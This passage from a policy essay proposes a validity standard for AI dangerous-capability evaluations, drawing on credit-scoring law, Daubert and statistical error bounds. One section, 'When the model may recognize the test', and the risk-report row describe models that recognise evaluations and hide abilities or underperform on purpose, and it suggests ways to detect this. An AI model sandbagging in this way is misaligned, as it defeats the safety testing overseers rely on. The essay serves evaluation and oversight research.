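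The sixth clause applies similar logic to public safety. It requires a developer to prove that an evaluation is valid before relying on a reassuring result to go without protections. The developer can add protections after a worrying result without that proof.

There is also a statistical reason for treating the two results differently. Suppose that before a test, experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is above the threshold. If *d* is that chance, *s* the share of models above the threshold that would show the ability in the test, and *f* the share of models below it that would appear to, then after a test that shows nothing, the chance that the model is above the threshold is

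*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

Here are three invented tests.

| Test | Models above the threshold that show the ability | Models below it that appear to | Chance of being above if nothing shows | Chance of being above if the ability shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | 40% | 5% | 14% | 67% |
| Easy tasks, good elicitation | 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Realistic tasks, good elicitation | 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |

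With poor elicitation, a reassuring result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 to 14 percent, but an alarming result raises it to 67 percent. This is because testers who barely try will miss many dangerous models but will seldom make a harmless one look dangerous. A reassuring result can therefore be nearly useless for clearing a model, even when an alarming result from the same test would be fairly good evidence of danger.

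The second row of the table shows the opposite pattern, which Luca Righetti has described. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarizes his point that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is easier than helping someone build a weapon. This holds when the test is easy and elicitation is good. Such a test could meet the draft's first five clauses and clear a model that fails it, while a pass would mainly be a reason to run a harder test.

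Some evaluations that fail the standard are also poor alarms. If a model found the answers online, its high score is weak evidence of its ability. An alarm from an evaluation that fails the standard should therefore require the developer to add safeguards or run a sound test within a set time, but it should not be treated as settling how capable the model is.

The analogy with the age rule is imperfect in a few ways. Regulation B bars even a valid scorecard from counting old age against an applicant, because Congress wanted to protect older people whatever the records showed, whereas the draft lets a valid test justify lighter safeguards. Favoring an elderly applicant costs a lender little, while a false alarm could delay a medical tool that many people need. A lender whose scorecard fails can fall back on loan officers, who have approved loans for generations and seen which ones went bad,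 but an AI developer's experts have no comparable experience of catastrophes.

The closest published proposal comes from Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, who are concerned with AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. They want institutions to justify each claim in a "Validity Case", which an assessor would resolve in one of four ways:

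- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may make only that use of it.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

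The draft borrows its duty to reopen decisions from the last of these. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall published weights, so the evaluation has to be sound before the weights are released. Mukundan and colleagues also write that an institution must not treat uncertainty as proof of something bad about a person. The draft likewise puts the burden on whoever relies on the claim, by forbidding them to treat uncertainty as proof of something good about a model.

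### Three cases under the draft

| Clause | Novice biology trial | Cyber tests of Kimi K3 | Anthropic's August risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparison | Met for novices, doubtful for determined attackers | Partly met: stronger models passed, but the network had no defenders | Not met: a model good at hiding misconduct could also do badly on purpose |
| 2. Stated decision | Not met: main outcome chosen in advance, but tied to no release | Not met: testers were not trying to clear the model | Partly met: clear claims, but no evident boundary between "low" and the next rating |
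| 3. Margin and error rate | Not met: no margin, and could not exclude a doubled success rate | Not met: no margin, and one success in ten network attacks | Not met: main claims are verbal |
| 4. Retesting | Difficult: took eight weeks, and the models changed meanwhile | Easy: a program can rerun the tasks | Partly met: periodic, but newer models came out before the first review |
| 5. Model and deployment | Not met: participants used models from three companies | Met for the model, not for well-defended targets | Mostly met for the company's own use of its July models |
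| 6. Permitted use | Warning of modest uplift | Warning about weakly defended networks | Grounds for safeguards, but not sufficient proof of low risk |

None of the three qualifies, though nobody designed them to meet these clauses. The cyber tests would be the easiest to repair. Testers could set a margin, add flaws from many other programs to the set of browser flaws, and put defenders on the network. A biology trial could meet the statistical clause with about six times as many participants, but its result would still apply only to the models used in it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that good internal validity shows that access to AI caused a difference, but not that other versions of the AI would cause it too.

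The risk report is a harder case because no single margin could cover an argument that combines tests, incidents and opinions about eight ways of causing harm. But individual tests in the report could qualify as sound while the overall rating remained a judgment, just as a credit score can qualify even if a loan officer then reviews it. Readers could then see how much of the rating depended on sound tests and how much on judgment.

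### There are no catastrophes to predict

A lender can compare its credit scores with actual defaults. Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider a score's historical record of predicting borrowers' behavior when it wrote rules for the credit scores that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use (FHFA 2019). AI evaluations have no such record for the gravest harms, and the absence of catastrophes so far doesn't prove much. Even if 30 similar models had been released without causing a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of the next model causing one would be almost 10 percent, and the next model is usually more capable.

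This objection is correct, and no wording of a standard can remove it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that established risk methods from other safety-critical industries are of limited use for frontier AI. Developers have to rely on proxies, but they can still measure how well one proxy predicts another. They can check whether models with higher scores on automated tasks give people more help in trials, or whether a model's success on a practice network predicts its success on one with defenders.

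Such checks are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose an automated score has a correlation of *r*₁ with the results of human trials, and those results have a correlation of *r*₂ with the real harm. The correlation between the score and the harm can then be anywhere in the range

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1. If both are 0.6, it is −0.28 to 1, so even with two fairly good correlations, a higher score might go with less harm. Evaluators can know *r*₁ but have to argue for *r*₂, and the argument is easier when the proxy closely resembles the harm. A developer might therefore do better to spend its budget on a few realistic tests than on many loosely related ones.

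Evaluators can also be wrong about what a catastrophe requires. Google DeepMind's argument assumed that a model would need the stealth of the best humans to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Its outside reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. Even a perfectly valid test of stealth would not have measured that danger.

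### Release decides which outcomes anyone sees

A lender can learn whether people repay only by lending to them. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where performance records cover mainly the people an employer hired. In AI, real-world harms can come only from deployed models, and test results influence which models developers deploy and with what safeguards.

Safeguards can make a good test appear to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that without safeguards, a model scoring above the threshold would lead to ten serious attacks a year and a model scoring below it to two. If the developer adds safeguards only to the first model, and they stop nine attacks in ten, it will lead to one attack a year while the other still leads to two. Someone who compared scores with attacks and ignored the safeguards would conclude that high scores predict less harm.

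Some lenders deal with the problem by approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cutoff and seeing who repays. A developer should not release dangerous models at random, but it can learn something from models it holds back by testing them in isolation, and from released models by comparing attempted misuse with the misuse that got past the safeguards.

Developers can also retest old models with new methods. Suppose a model failed 40 tasks before its release, and a year later testers with better tools get the same model to complete six of them. The model could then do at least 15 percent of the tasks it was recorded as failing. An error rate calculated this way across several models would show how far to trust the next evaluation in which a model completes no tasks, as back-testing shows a lender how far to trust its credit scores. The rate would still be a minimum, because the newer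 methods may also miss capabilities.

### When the model may recognize the test

A model might fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it has recognized the test and is hiding the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that models are increasingly likely to identify tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them. If both explanations predict a score of zero, evaluators can't distinguish them by adding more tasks of the same kind. Mukundan and colleagues call this non-identifiability and describe it as a limit on what the evidence can show rather than a shortage of data.

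To check for a hidden ability, testers could train a copy of the model on some of the tasks and see whether its score on the others rises much more than practice should explain. They could also examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Neither method is certain to work, but the ability would stay undetected only if both failed.

Under the draft, a score of zero meets the first clause only if the developer has good evidence that the model was trying. This may eventually make it impossible to prove by testing that the strongest models lack a capability. The draft would then rightly prevent developers from presenting a zero as proof when they can't tell whether the model was unable or not trying. They would have to rely on safeguards instead. Safeguards also need testing, but testers can try to defeat them without depending on the model's cooperation.

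### A young science and a thick file

AI evaluation has far fewer accepted methods than statistics had in 1977. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in practice, and other authors describe the field as an immature science or even an art. A law that required today's methods might preserve their mistakes.

The Federal Reserve Board avoided this in 1985 by letting any sound statistical method qualify. The draft likewise specifies what the developer must establish and leaves most methods open. A regulator could list suitable methods in a commentary and update it every year. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls for evaluation science and best practice to advance alongside longer-term standards.

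Requiring "accepted" methods is still a weak point, because a method can be popular and wrong. For example, the usual error bar for a model that fails every task runs from zero to zero. A better standard would require the method to work in simulation. When testers generate thousands of artificial test results with a known success rate, the method's 95 percent intervals should contain that rate about 95 percent of the time, including when the rate is close to zero.

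Another worry is that developers would write longer documents without running better tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews advice on evaluation, found much less discussion of how to carry out tests than of how to report them, as if the main fault were poor disclosure. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, recalls that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. Those bodies existed formally but were not designed to challenge anyone. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that the more predictable a reporting requirement is, the more easily companies can satisfy it while defeating its purpose.

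A developer could record a decision, a margin and an error rate, as the draft requires, and still choose tasks it knew its model would fail. Someone outside the company therefore has to rerun part of the test, try to elicit more from the model, check whether the tasks resemble the threat, and be able to publish the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluation on the companies' terms may become normal, and that independent evaluation already relies on the goodwill of a few of them. Without an independent reviewer, the six clauses would probably improve honest developers' tests but do little to constrain dishonest ones.

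### Delay

Demanding proof has a downside even when a model is harmless. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* points out that China's best models are only months behind America's and that most are openly available, so holding back an American model may leave a similar one in circulation. That argument applies to delay in general, but it is weaker for a model that would give attackers something they cannot already get.

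To see how often the draft would delay a harmless model, suppose a regulator sets the margin at a 10 percent success rate and the error rate at 5 percent, and a model's true success rate is 2 percent.

| Independent tasks | Most successes allowed | Chance that the 2% model qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% |
| 100 | 4 | 95% |

With 29 tasks, nearly half of such models would fail to qualify despite being well below the margin, compared with only one in 20 with 100 tasks. A developer in a hurry would therefore want a larger test, although small companies might struggle to pay for the extra tasks.

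Failing to qualify also does not prohibit release. The developer loses one argument and has to rely on safeguards, as OpenAI already must for Astra's cyber abilities. The draft can accommodate the preference stated in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (Pethokoukis, 2026), because it defines when a grade should be believed and leaves open whether anyone needs permission.

Companies may face government interference even without a validity standard. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 after its release because the Commerce Department had put it under export controls, and OpenAI then came under similar pressure from the White House. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A known standard would at least let a company prepare its evidence before an official asked for it.

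### Daubert, and warnings that fall short of proof

American courts already have a test for scientific evidence. For much of the twentieth century, most admitted a technique only if the scientific community generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court replaced that rule in the federal courts in 1993 and made trial judges the gatekeepers. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) lists five factors that a judge considers:

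- whether anyone can test the technique and prove it wrong
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- whether experts generally accept it

The same paper applies these factors to watermarks, hidden signals meant to identify AI-generated content. Their critical weakness is the error rate, because evidence with an unstable or unknown error rate is hard to admit. An inability argument would have the same weakness. It is testable, since anyone can rerun a set of cyber tasks, but nobody knows how often such arguments have cleared a dangerous model. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) similarly concludes that many forensic tools may fall short without thorough independent validation.

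*Daubert* has advantages over the draft. A judge can weigh the factors differently for a new method, so the test adapts to a young science. The judge, rather than the party offering the evidence, also decides whether it is good enough, whereas Regulation B initially leaves that decision to the creditor.

The courts' standard for admitting evidence is a poor model in other respects. A judge rules on evidence in a particular dispute, often years after the harm, and has no reason to order a new test when the technology changes. More important, the standard is equally strict for evidence of danger and evidence of safety. Suppose a small trial suggests that a model doubles novices' chance of making a pathogen, but the result just misses statistical significance. A judge might reasonably exclude it from a lawsuit, where a company could lose a great deal of money on weak evidence, but a developer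 would be reckless to ignore it before releasing the model.

*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that the peer review and general acceptance factors can become a significant barrier to expert evidence that contests or relies on algorithms. The barrier can also protect people. In one murder case, prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunshots by sound, after a dispute over general acceptance. Whether the barrier is desirable depends on who is harmed by admitting weak evidence and who is harmed by excluding it.

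A validity standard for AI could be misused in the same way. A company might dismiss an outside researcher's warning because the researcher's test did not meet the official clauses, and officials might accept that. The sixth clause is meant partly to prevent this by allowing evaluations that fail the standard to still serve as warnings. A regulator should state outright that the clauses limit what a developer may claim about safety, and that failing them is never a sufficient reason to dismiss evidence of danger. The draft should take two things from *Daubert*: the known error rate, which it already includes, and the outside judge, which it still lacks.
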